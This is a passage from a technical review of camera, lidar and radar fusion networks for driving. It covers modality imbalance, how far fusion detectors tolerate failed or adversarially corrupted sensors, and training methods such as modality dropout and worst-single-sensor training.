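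In a real network, the encoders learn the features too. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) show in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* that the same thing can happen there, using a network that joins sound and image features before a linear classifier. Both encoders' gradients contain the same factor, which for the correct class is the predicted probability minus 1. If lidar features had already raised the probability of the correct class, "car", to 0.95, that factor would be −0.05, compared with −0.5 if the network were still undecided between two classes. The camera encoder would then receive a tenth of the gradient, however poor its features were.

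Peng and colleagues tested what each encoder had learned by freezing both after joint training and fitting a new classifier to each. On VGGSound, a dataset of short videos labelled by sound, both encoders did worse than encoders trained separately, and the gap was larger for the image encoder. The joint network still reached 49.1% accuracy, compared with 44.3% for a network trained only on sound and 31.0% for one trained only on images. A fusion network can therefore beat its single-sensor versions, as the camera–lidar detectors do, without having learned to use both inputs well.

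### Overfitting, greed and chance

Sometimes the extra input lowers accuracy. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise human actions in video. A network that used only the images classified 72.6% of videos correctly. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow (a measure of how the pixels move) lowered it to 70.0%. Either larger network could have matched the image-only one by ignoring the extra inputs, but training didn't produce that solution.

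They blame overfitting, which is learning patterns in the training data that don't hold elsewhere. Their overfitting-to-generalisation ratio compares the two during a stretch of training:

$$\text{OGR} = \left|\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta G}\right|$$

$\Delta G$ is the improvement in loss on held-out data, and $\Delta O$ is the growth of the gap between held-out and training loss. The sound branch overfitted most and the image branch least, so a single training schedule didn't suit both. Stopping early, for instance, tended to leave the image branch undertrained.

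Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, trains a separate classifier for each input alongside the shared one, and weights each classifier's loss in proportion to $G/O^2$. An input that overfits twice as much for the same gain gets a quarter of the weight. Accuracy was 75.8% with this method, compared with 71.7% for ordinary joint training in the same test. Wang, Tran and Feiszli mention that other researchers have used it to combine point clouds with images for 3D object detection.

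Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that a network comes to rely on whichever input it can learn from fastest, and then stops learning to use the other. They measure this with the **conditional utilisation rate**. For two inputs $m_0$ and $m_1$, the rate for $m_1$ is

$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A(f_0) - A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}$$

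$A(f_0)$ is the accuracy of the branch that processes $m_0$ while it also receives information from $m_1$. $A(f_0')$ is its accuracy when fixed average values replace that information. In one network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour, meaning that the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost only 1% without colour information.

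Wu and colleagues trained the networks many times with different learning rates and starting weights. When both inputs were copies of the same data, neither copy had an advantage on average. When the inputs differed, the networks consistently relied more on one of them, with an average difference in utilisation of about 0.4 for gestures. Stronger regularisation, which pushes weights towards zero, increased the imbalance in a test with front and rear views of 3D objects.

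The input a network learns from fastest isn't necessarily the most reliable. In another test, each example was a handwritten digit shown once in grey and once in a colour. The colour indicated the digit in the training data but was a poor guide in the validation data. A network trained on the grey images alone was right 99% of the time, but one trained on both versions was right only 45% of the time.

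In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove that such competition can occur even without a consistent difference in speed. Their model adds together the features from two inputs, each with its own one-layer encoder. Each input is sometimes too weak to identify the class alone, so a good network would need both. They show that gradient descent nevertheless learns sufficient features from only a subset of the inputs, those that happen to correlate better with their encoders' random starting weights.

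When Huang and colleagues trained a network jointly on product images and text, its image encoder ended up with zero accuracy on some classes that an image-only network could partly recognise. If driving networks behave similarly, a detector could depend on the camera for bicycles and on lidar for cars, and a single figure averaged over all classes would not show this.

Starting weights may therefore determine which input a network relies on when the inputs are similar, but a large difference in learning speed probably outweighs them. The papers on video classification and modality competition call their networks "late fusion", but these networks join learned features, so the results apply to deep fusion. In a late-fusion system with separately trained detectors, the sensors share no gradient, so modality competition can't occur.

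### Slowing down the stronger input

The remedy that Peng and colleagues propose, on-the-fly gradient modulation, compares the two inputs during training. It estimates how much probability each input's features alone give to the correct class, and takes the ratio $\rho$ of the stronger to the weaker. It then multiplies the stronger encoder's gradient by

$$k = 1 - \tanh(\alpha\rho)$$

and leaves the weaker encoder's gradient unchanged. The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an input that is twice as strong as the other, $k$ is 0.24, so the stronger encoder learns at about a quarter of its normal speed. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) explains that this slows training as a whole, which gives the weaker input more time to learn before the shared error disappears.

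Random variation in the gradient can help a network generalise. Reducing the gradient also reduces this variation, so Peng and colleagues add noise to compensate. Together the two changes raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.9% on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors speaking with different emotions. On VGGSound the gain was much smaller, from 49.1% to 50.6%.

Balance probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. On CREMA-D, adding noise without modulation reached 60.2%, compared with 59.0% for modulation without added noise. Even with both changes, neither encoder was as good as the best network trained on one input.

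Wu and colleagues' rebalancing method adds training steps that update the neglected branch. It raised accuracy from 45% to 91% on the coloured digits, where the dominant input was misleading. On gestures, accuracy rose only from 79.8% to 80.2%, and the average gap in utilisation fell from about 0.4 to 0.3.

### Why a preferred input is an easier target

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, connect this imbalance to attacks. They analyse a classifier that joins the features of two encoders and scores each class with a linear layer. An attack succeeds when the score of a wrong class $j$ catches up with that of the correct class $y$. The gap between the two scores is

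$$h_y - h_j = c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta$$

The margin $\zeta_m$ measures how clearly the features of modality $m$ favour the correct class, and $c_m$ is the weight that the classifier gives to that margin. $\beta$ is a constant for each pair of classes. $\tau_m$ limits how fast the margin can change as the modality's input changes, so the product $\eta_m = c_m\tau_m$ limits how strongly an attacker can affect the gap by changing that input.

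If the attacker changes both inputs, the total change has to be at least

$$\frac{h_y - h_j}{\sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2}}$$

If the attacker changes only modality $m$, the minimum is

$$\frac{h_y - h_j}{\eta_m}$$

The numerator is the same whichever input the attacker chooses, so the guarantee is weakest for the modality with the largest $\eta$.

In the linear example, $\eta$ is the weight, and the output has to fall from 1 to 0 before the network stops favouring "car". That takes a change of 2.1 in the lidar feature alone or 8.5 in the camera feature alone. Changing both features takes a combined change of 2.06, which is 3% less than changing the lidar feature alone. When one modality dominates this much, attacking the other as well adds little.

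Relying more on one modality makes the network easier to attack in two ways. The network gives that modality more weight, so any change to it has a larger effect. The network also learns less from the other modality, whose margin stays small and adds little to the total margin that the attacker has to overcome.

Whether a modality is the easiest target depends on $\tau$ as well as its weight. An input that contributes little to accuracy can still be dangerous if small changes to it cause large changes in its features. This may be why an image can fool DeepInteraction so easily, but that is only a guess, because Yang and colleagues didn't study driving systems.

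The formulas also give only a lower bound on the size of a successful attack. An attack smaller than the bound must fail, but a larger one may fail too, so a lower bound for one modality doesn't prove that it is easier to attack. The formulas measure changes to both inputs on one scale, which makes little sense for pixels and lidar points.

The experiments do support the prediction for sound and images. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of videos of human actions, ordinary joint training produced a network that preferred sound. Its accuracy was 0.643 on clean data and changed as follows:

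| What happens to one input | Images affected | Sound affected |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 0.616 | 0.110 |
| Input missing | 0.480 | 0.230 |

### Does rebalancing make a network more robust?

It would be natural to expect that a more balanced network is also harder to attack. Yang and colleagues tested this with three rebalancing methods and with their own training procedure. The table gives accuracy when an attacker alters both inputs:

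| Training method | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 0.268 | 0.431 | 0.056 |
| Gradient-Blending | 0.344 | 0.205 | 0.174 |
| On-the-fly gradient modulation | 0.270 | 0.377 | 0.069 |
| Prototypical Modal Rebalance | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.059 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 0.468 | 0.433 | 0.124 |
| Adversarial training | 0.507 | 0.598 | 0.409 |
| Their method with adversarial training | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.414 |

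On UCF101, which combines images with optical flow, all three rebalancing methods made the network less robust. Gradient-Blending cut accuracy under attack by more than half, even though it raised accuracy on clean data from 0.742 to 0.784. On-the-fly modulation hardly helped on the other two datasets either.

In the linear example, making each sensor supply half of the output requires raising the camera weight to 1 and lowering the lidar weight to 0.25. An attacker would then have to change the lidar feature by 4 instead of 2.1, but the camera feature by only 1 instead of 8.5. Balancing the network therefore reduces the smallest change an attacker needs from 2.1 to 1, because the weak camera feature needs a large weight that also amplifies false data.

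Better camera features would help more than a larger weight. If the camera encoder learned to output 2 for a car, as the lidar encoder does, training would give both features a weight of 0.25, and an attacker would have to change either feature by 4. Better features might still not help if the encoder had also become more sensitive to its input, because it would then amplify the attack too.

Yang and colleagues' method addresses both problems in turn. It first trains the network to enlarge the smaller of the two margins, then freezes the encoders and adjusts the modality weights to raise the guaranteed bound. On Kinetics-Sounds, the method tripled accuracy under an attack on sound alone, from 0.110 to 0.327. Accuracy under an attack on the images was still about twice as high, at 0.682, so most of the imbalance remained.

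Adversarial training alone was more robust than their method alone on all three datasets. Combining the two gave a clear further gain on Kinetics-Sounds but added only about half a point on the other two.

### Blurred cameras and missing radar points

For driving, Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of attacks on camera and radar. Their five models include two object detectors, CRN and RADIANT, and three networks that estimate the distance to each part of the scene. They applied eight kinds of image corruption and three kinds of radar corruption, one sensor at a time. The table shows the results for the strongest Gaussian blur and for removing 70% of the radar points:

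| Model (measure) | Clean | Camera blurred | Clean, radar test | Radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN (mAP) | 0.473 | 0.353 | 0.575 | 0.559 |
| RADIANT (mAP) | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.370 |
| RC-PDA (depth error) | 0.831 | 1.910 | 0.884 | 0.920 |
| Cam&mmWave (depth error) | 2.037 | 10.533 | 2.037 | 2.091 |
| DORN (depth error) | 2.384 | 4.68 | 2.258 | 2.307 |

(Zhou and colleagues list two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, of which the table shows the first.)

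The camera and radar tests start from different clean scores for four of the five models, so only relative changes are comparable. CRN lost 25% of its mAP when the camera images were blurred and 3% when most of the radar points were missing. Blur multiplied Cam&mmWave's depth error by five, while missing radar points raised it by less than 3%.

The researchers' explanation is that images provide dense features throughout the scene, while radar adds a few distance measurements. The models also filter the radar returns and often learn to give uncertain ones a low weight, but they don't discount camera data in a similar way. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it by retraining a model without the filters.

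The size of the asymmetry is much less certain, because the corruptions are fixed rather than optimised, and their severity has no common scale across sensors. Heavy blur destroys most of the detail in an image, while a radar scan reduced to 30% of its points may still include a return from most cars. An optimised radar attack could instead remove just the points on the car ahead.

Only the front camera was altered, and CRN also uses the other cameras. Under almost every kind of strong blur, CRN's mAP levelled off at around 0.35 and RADIANT's at around 0.27. Once the front image is useless, more blur can't lower the score further, and the remaining score probably comes from objects in other directions. The loss directly ahead of the car could therefore be much greater than 25%.

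For object detection, the radar tests also omit the error in velocity, which radar measures best. They report mAP and the error in position, so false radar data could give a detected car the wrong speed without changing either score.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating how reliable each sensor is at every moment and weighting its features accordingly. They note that an attacked sensor can be wrong with high confidence, so its own uncertainty isn't enough to judge its reliability. They haven't built or tested such a system.

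### Estimating each sensor's importance

Zhu and colleagues use an attack to estimate how much a fusion system depends on each sensor. Using the boards described earlier, the software optimises only their location to attack lidar, only their orientation to attack radar, or only their colours to attack the camera. Each time, it records the largest change in the fused system's confidence. It then normalises the values for each scene and averages them over many scenes. The results for seven systems were:

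| System | Fusion | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Late | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Deep | 0.81 | 0.19 | – |
| CRFNet | Deep | – | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Radarnet | Deep | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| LFusion | Deep | – | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | Cascaded | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

In every deep or cascaded system, one sensor accounted for more than two thirds of the effect. Which sensor it was varied, even among the systems that combine only camera and radar. RRPN, for example, uses radar to choose which parts of the image to examine, so hiding a car from the radar is nearly always enough to make the system miss it. The camera dominance that Zhou and colleagues found therefore comes from the models they chose and doesn't apply to camera–radar fusion in general.

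Zhu and colleagues conclude that WBFusion, the late-fusion system, is more robust because its three sensors matter about equally. This doesn't follow from the shares alone, because they add up to 1 for every system. A system whose confidence falls by 0.08 under the lidar attack and 0.02 under the camera attack gets the same shares as one whose confidence falls by 0.8 and 0.2 under the same attacks. Only the second system is likely to stop detecting the car.

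The shares also depend on the attack used to measure them. A small coloured board may be a weaker attack on the camera than a pattern covering the whole road, and would then understate the camera's importance. BEVFusion's camera share is only 0.19, yet the road patches described earlier badly degraded pedestrian detection in both systems named BEVFusion.

### Robustness or disuse?

When corrupting a sensor has no effect, the sensor may be well protected, or the network may hardly use it. Removing the sensor helps to distinguish these cases. If removal reduces accuracy a lot but an attack reduces it only a little, the network uses the sensor and resists the attack. In the Kinetics-Sounds network, removing the images reduced accuracy by 16 points, but attacking them reduced it by less than 3, so disuse alone doesn't explain the network's resistance to that attack.

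If neither reduces performance much, the network may not be using the sensor, or the other sensor may provide the same information. A low conditional utilisation rate is ambiguous in the same way, because a second copy of a useful input also adds nothing. Removing the other sensor would distinguish these cases, because a network that has learned to use both should still work reasonably well.

CRN does poorly on this test. It hardly needed most of its radar points while the camera worked, but when the front camera was blurred, accuracy dropped sharply even though the radar data was intact. CRN seems to tolerate bad radar data because it makes little use of radar to find objects, rather than because it is robust. An attacker therefore gains little by faking radar returns, but the radar is also not much of a backup.

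Training CRN to rely more on radar could make radar a better backup but would also give radar attacks more influence. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard each attack is to carry out, and CRN already relies most on the camera, which is usually the easiest sensor to attack. A detector that relies mainly on lidar depends on a sensor that is harder to attack, although an attacker may still succeed through its camera.

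## Does tolerance of a failed sensor carry over to an attacked one?

CRN's radar was a poor backup for a blurred camera, but several newer camera–lidar detectors cope much better when a sensor fails. Without lidar, they keep more than half of their accuracy, while older ones detect almost nothing. This is mainly because their training included examples in which one sensor's data were missing. An attacked sensor still supplies data, so it may never trigger what the network learned from those examples.

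### Missing, degraded and false data

Suppose a car is parked in view of the camera. If a cable has come loose, the image is **missing**, and the software receives a black picture or nothing. If there is mud on the lens, the image is **degraded**, so it shows less of the scene, but what it shows is there. If the parked car carries an adversarial pattern, the image is what this section calls **false**. It is sharp and complete, but the network computes features from it that indicate an empty road.

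A network can easily learn to recognise a black image, because all black images are the same. Mud and fog vary more, but they don't depend on the network's weights. An attacker looks for whatever input does the most damage to one particular network, and examples of ordinary faults are little help in predicting it.

Random noise in the camera input can be fairly harmless if nobody has optimised it to mislead the model. In *MetaBEV*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced all six camera images with random noise. BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score fell from 0.714 to 0.669, only slightly below the 0.675 it reached with blank images.

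An attacker with complete control of the camera could also choose to send a blank image. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss as before,

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x',\, x_L),\, y\big) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(0,\, x_L),\, y\big)$$

The worst unrestricted attack on a detector's cameras is therefore at least as damaging as losing them. The detector's score without cameras is the highest it could get under that attack, and its actual score may be lower. An attacker who can alter only part of the image could do more or less damage than losing the cameras would.

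### Why earlier detectors found nothing without lidar

Many earlier fusion detectors used lidar to decide where to read the image. Some, such as MVX-Net and PointAugmenting, read it only at the spots that lidar points project onto. Others, such as TransFusion, first find likely objects in the lidar data and then look up the matching image features. If the lidar fails, these detectors have no points or candidate objects to tell them where to look, so they never read the part of the image that shows a parked car, even though the car may be clear there.

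Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed BEVFusion-PKU to remove this dependency. Like BEVFusion-MIT, it predicts depths from the images alone and combines the two sensors' features only in the top-down grid. The camera branch therefore produces the same features whether or not the lidar works.

When the lidar data covered only a 120-degree sector in front of the car, BEVFusion-PKU reached an mAP of 0.415, compared with 0.210 for TransFusion. The detectors had been trained on similarly restricted data. TransFusion scored just two points higher than its lidar-only version, although its cameras still covered every direction.

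The separate branch was not enough alone. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the same restricted-view test on BEVFusion-PKU, apparently without the special training. The model scored 0.211, about the same as TransFusion's 0.203, and it scored 0 with no lidar.

The linear example from the previous section shows why. Joint training gave the camera feature a weight of only 0.118, so without lidar the output for a car drops from 1 to 0.118 × 0.5, or about 0.06. The camera feature is still present and correct, but training never required the network to rely on it.

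### Training with one sensor removed

The obvious remedy is to remove a sensor at random during training, which most papers call modality dropout. Write $m_C$ and $m_L$ for switches that are 1 when a sensor's data are present and 0 when they are missing. Training then looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(m_C\,x_C,\; m_L\,x_L),\, y\big)\Big]$$

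The switches have only three settings: both sensors, camera only, and lidar only. Adversarial training, covered in the next section, instead searches for the most harmful input and trains on it.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Modal Transformer*, applied dropout to a detector called CMT. It attaches a code for 3D position to every image and lidar feature. A set of object queries, each a learned guess at where an object might be, then collects information from both kinds of feature at once. The effect of dropout on mAP was large:

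| Training of CMT | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.691 | 0.487 | 0.000 |
| With dropout | 0.703 | 0.617 | 0.383 |

A version of CMT built for cameras alone scored 0.406, so the fusion network with dropout came close to a dedicated camera detector. Dropout also raised accuracy slightly when both sensors worked. When Yan and colleagues retrained BEVFusion the same way, it scored 0.32 on cameras alone, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on CMT's design.

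Cha, Joo and colleagues (2024) criticise CMT in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection* for extracting too little geometric information from its cameras when the lidar is missing.

### Fusion that accepts either sensor or both

Sensor dropout is a problem for networks that concatenate each sensor's features. If the lidar is missing, half of the combined features have to be filled with zeros, so the later layers receive input very unlike what they usually get.

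MetaBEV doesn't use zeros to stand in for a missing sensor. It starts with a learned query for each square of the top-down grid, and each query gathers features from the camera grid, the lidar grid or both. Separate layers determine where to sample each sensor's grid, so a missing sensor adds no terms to the sum. After ordinary training, MetaBEV still reached an mAP of only 0.029 without lidar. When Ge and colleagues trained it on cameras alone, lidar alone and both together in equal shares, its mAP without lidar was 0.390.

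Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023), in *UniBEV*, use a weighted average instead. For each feature channel,

$$F = \bar{A}_C\,F_C + \bar{A}_L\,F_L, \qquad \bar{A}_C + \bar{A}_L = 1$$

If the lidar is missing, the camera's weight becomes 1, and the fused features stay on roughly their usual scale. UniBEV also builds both grids with the same kind of encoder, so a car produces similar features at the same place in each. The averaging made little difference with cameras alone, where the same network scored 0.350 with the weighted average and 0.344 when it joined the features side by side.

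The choice of which sensor to drop mattered far more. When all the single-sensor training examples were lidar-only, UniBEV's camera-only mAP was 0.030. When they were all camera-only, its lidar-only mAP was still 0.455. The network learned to use lidar from the joint examples but needed examples without lidar to learn to use its cameras, as the theory of a dominant modality would predict.

### Choosing a decoder for each object

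Park and colleagues' detector, MoME, has three decoders, which turn object queries into boxes. One uses only camera features, one uses only lidar features and one uses both. A router chooses one decoder for each query, based on the features around the query's position in the image and in the lidar grid.

All three decoders are first trained on complete data. They are then frozen, and the router is trained with one sensor removed at random. The router's correct choice is the camera decoder if the lidar is missing, the lidar decoder if the camera is missing, and the combined decoder otherwise.

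A simpler approach is to run all three decoders and keep the most confident result. This lowered mAP on clean data to 0.334, because the decoders' confidence scores weren't comparable. It would also be a poor defence, since the attacks in earlier sections work by changing confidence scores.

The following mAP scores show how far the four tolerant designs differ from ordinary ones:

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
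|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.669 | 0.000 | 0.616 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.679 | 0.000 | 0.562 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.685 | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.699 | 0.000 | 0.539 |
| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.350 | 0.582 |
| MetaBEV | 0.680 | 0.390 | 0.636 |
| CMT | 0.703 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| MoME | 0.712 | 0.425 | 0.636 |

The gap between the upper and lower halves of the "No lidar" column is much too large to be an accident of testing. Differences within the lower half are less reliable because the detectors use different image networks and training procedures. For example, UniBEV was trained without the data augmentation that usually raises scores. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt MetaBEV under the same conditions, it scored only 0.259 without lidar, nine points below UniBEV.

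### Two designs from 2026

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, by Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), adds a fallback to detectors of the BEVFusion type. Their system, Grace-BEV, converts the images to a top-down grid in two ways, with and without guidance from lidar. A router calculates a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 from the average and maximum of the lidar features, and mixes the results:

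$$F_{\text{image}} = \alpha\,F_{\text{guided}} + (1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{independent}}$$

Zhang and colleagues train the independent path on images first, so that a working fallback exists before the network learns when to use it. With no lidar, this raised mAP from 0 to as much as 0.347. They warn that $\alpha$ isn't a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability. $\alpha$ also doesn't limit the lidar's influence, because the lidar features enter the fusion step directly.

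*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module after the fusion step of an existing detector. The module corrects unusual feature values and suppresses regions that seem damaged. The reported gain is 4.4% mAP in low light but only 1.2% when cameras drop out.

### Weather, mud and partial failures

Real sensor faults are often partial. The nuScenes-R benchmark simulates several such faults, and Park and colleagues used it along with a test that reduces the number of lidar beams. They divided each detector's average mAP under failure by its mAP on clean data. By this measure, MoME kept 80.5% of its accuracy, CMT 78.4%, UniBEV 75.8% and MetaBEV 75.4%. SparseFusion was the best of the rest at 62.4%, and TransFusion was the worst fusion detector at 54.4%.

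The ratios don't all cover the same tests. MetaBEV's figure matches the average of two tests, complete loss of lidar and complete loss of cameras. The ranking also doesn't show how much the results depend on the type of fault. With simulated mud on the cameras, SparseFusion scored 0.672, ahead of MoME at 0.656 and CMT at 0.650.

Weather gave a similarly mixed picture on nuScenes-C, a second set of simulated corruptions:

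| Detector | Fog | Snow | Sun glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.537 | 0.633 | 0.551 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.541 | 0.628 | 0.644 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.548 | 0.624 | 0.649 |
| CMT | 0.663 | 0.626 | 0.636 |
| MoME | 0.679 | 0.635 | 0.652 |

CMT and MoME were more than ten points ahead in fog but had almost no advantage in snow. Tolerance of a missing sensor therefore carries over to only some kinds of degraded data, even when there is no attacker.

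nuScenes-C also contains alignment errors, but Park and colleagues tested only the three weather conditions, so this ranking doesn't cover misaligned sensors. The six partial faults in the MetaBEV study don't include calibration or timing errors either. This is an important omission, given how much damage a single late lidar frame did in the timestamp experiments.

### Would the fallback ever be used?

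MoME's router sent 92% of queries to the camera decoder when the lidar was missing, and all of them to the lidar decoder when the cameras were missing. With less complete faults, it mostly behaved as if nothing had happened:

| Condition | Combined decoder | Lidar decoder | Camera decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Mud on cameras | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Lidar points missing from objects | 90% | 0% | 10% |
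| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Snow | 95% | 0% | 5% |

These shares cover all queries, most of which probably concern places without an object, so the router may have treated the few affected objects correctly. Still, its training contained no example of a sensor that was present but wrong. A patched image has normal brightness, detail and contrast, so it resembles the training examples in which the combined decoder was the right choice. In that decoder, false camera features can outweigh clean lidar features.

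UniBEV has a similar problem. Its channel weights are fixed after training, with about 41% going to the camera. The lidar takes over that share only if the camera's input is missing, so a camera that supplies false features keeps its full weight.

In Grace-BEV, the router receives only a summary of the lidar features over the whole grid. A few false points in one place would hardly change the average, and might not change the maximum if there are real cars nearby. The router could therefore keep relying on the lidar-guided path when the lidar data show a car that doesn't exist.

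All this is inference from the designs. A limited search found no studies of optimised attacks on CMT, MetaBEV, UniBEV or MoME. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on detectors that have separate sensor branches but no dropout training.

BEVFusion-PKU is the best example of a detector that tolerated the loss of a camera but not a false image. When Liang and colleagues removed its front camera, mAP fell only from 0.679 to 0.659. The road patch described earlier left every camera working but more than halved the detector's mAP. The patch was tested at a single junction and the camera removal on the full validation set, so the sizes of the two drops aren't directly comparable.

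DeepInteraction shows the same pattern. It kept 77% of its mAP with all six cameras blank, but in the traffic-cone test by Cui and colleagues, altering the front image alone made it miss the cone at every position. It might have done better with no images, though nobody measured its confidence in the cone with blank cameras.

Could dropout training have prevented this? In the linear example, suppose half of the training examples contain both features, a quarter only the camera feature and a quarter only the lidar feature. The squared error is smallest with a camera weight of 1.2 and a lidar weight of 0.3. Each sensor alone then gives an output of 0.6 for a car, and the two together give 1.2. The table shows how far an attacker has to move one feature to bring the output down to zero while both sensors are present:

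| Training | Lidar feature | Camera feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| With dropout | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Dropout makes the lidar attack about twice as hard but the camera attack more than eight times as easy. The network learns to work without lidar by giving more weight to a weak camera feature, which also amplifies false camera data. A real network can learn better camera features instead of only raising their weight, so this isn't a prediction for CMT or MoME. But it shows that a network can score better with a sensor missing and also be easier to attack.

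### When to discard a sensor deliberately

A detector that tolerates a failed sensor would help under attack if something else told it to ignore the attacked sensor. Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of fallback for camera–radar systems when one sensor is severely degraded. A later section discusses how to decide which sensor to suspect, but the scores above show how sure the system would have to be of that decision.

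Write $A_{\text{both}}$ for accuracy with two clean sensors, $A_{\text{attack}}$ for accuracy when one of them is attacked and still in use, and $A_{\text{rest}}$ for accuracy after discarding it. If the probability that the suspected sensor is under attack is $q$, and the other sensor is known to be clean, discarding raises expected accuracy when

$$q > \frac{A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{attack}}}$$

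Suppose an attack on either sensor would reduce MoME's mAP to 0.3, a figure invented for illustration. Given MoME's scores, discarding the camera would be worthwhile if the probability of an attack on it were above 18%. The threshold for discarding the lidar would be 70%, because MoME loses much more accuracy without it. If accuracy were still higher with the attacked sensor than with the other sensor alone, it would be better to keep the attacked sensor even if the attack were certain.

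Average accuracy is a crude measure here, since one hidden car directly ahead may matter more than everything else in the scene. A router like MoME's could in principle discard the camera only for the suspicious object and keep using it everywhere else. This would reduce accuracy much less than discarding the camera entirely, provided the alarm could locate the attack.

The calculation also assumes that the other sensor has not been attacked. The system is left with only false data if it discards the wrong sensor, or if it discards either one when an object fools both camera and lidar. An attacker could also trigger the fallback by interfering with the camera just enough to make the system switch it off. The car would then depend on lidar alone, and lidar-only detectors often accepted crude false points that three of the fusion detectors almost always rejected.

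## Can training make a network tolerate one hostile input?

Sensor dropout teaches a network to cope with missing data. Developers can prepare it for false data by corrupting one sensor's data at a time during training. This worked best in an experiment where the network had three inputs and learned to identify the corrupted one. In another study, training against attacks on one sensor often made a camera–lidar detector easier to attack through the other sensor, and sometimes through the same one.

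### Training on the worst corrupted sensor

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, use a linear model to show why training on clean data isn't enough. The correct output depends on something only the camera measures, something only the lidar measures, and something both measure:

$$y = \beta_C z_C + \beta_L z_L + \beta_S z_S$$

The network receives the shared feature $z_S$ from both sensors, and gives the camera's copy the weight $g_C$ and the lidar's copy the weight $g_L$. On clean data the output is correct whenever $g_C + g_L = \beta_S$, so the split between the two weights only matters when a sensor fails. If random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ affects every camera feature, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(\beta_C^2 + g_C^2)$, and the formula for the lidar is the same with $L$ in place of $C$.

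Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\beta_C = 1$, $\beta_L = 2$ and $\beta_S = 3$. Three of the possible splits give these errors, in units of $\sigma^2$:

| Source of the shared feature | $g_C$ | $g_L$ | Error with noisy camera | Error with noisy lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Mostly camera | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The last split has the smallest worst-case error. To find it, Kim and Ghosh train on the loss for whichever single sensor does the most damage when corrupted:

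$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxSSN}} = \max_i\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + \epsilon_i,\; x_{-i}),\, y\big)$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise added to sensor $i$, and $x_{-i}$ is the clean data from the other sensors. The more common method adds noise to all sensors at once. In the linear model, this leads to the equal split, whose worst error is 25% higher than the best possible.

For a deep network, the training alternates between clean and corrupted batches. For each corrupted batch, the software adds noise to each sensor in turn and updates the network on the version with the highest loss. Kim and Ghosh also designed a fusion layer. AVOD, the detector they tested, normally averages the camera and lidar features channel by channel. Their layer instead learns which channels to mix, with a penalty that keeps the mixing sparse, so some features from each sensor can pass through unmixed.

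They trained AVOD on KITTI and measured its average precision for cars of moderate difficulty, first on clean data and then with heavy random noise in whichever sensor did more harm:

| Training data | Averaging: clean | Averaging: one noisy sensor | New layer: clean | New layer: one noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 72.7 | 41.8 | 67.7 | 54.0 |
| Noise in both sensors | 66.7 | 52.7 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
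| Noise in the worse sensor | 67.1 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 60.4 |

With ordinary averaging, the new loss recovered about 20 of the 31 points that noise had cost. It also made the detector more balanced, reducing the gap between a noisy camera and noisy lidar from 22 points to 3. Kim and Ghosh say that their methods preserve accuracy on clean data, but in this table the new loss lowered it by 5.6 points, and the new layer alone lowered it by 5.0. (With averaging, the loss cost less than half a point on KITTI's easy and hard cars.)

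All the experiments used random noise or deleted lines of data, not inputs chosen by an attacker. In the tests on AVOD described earlier, the new loss and layer helped much more against attacks that created false vehicles than against attacks that hid real ones.

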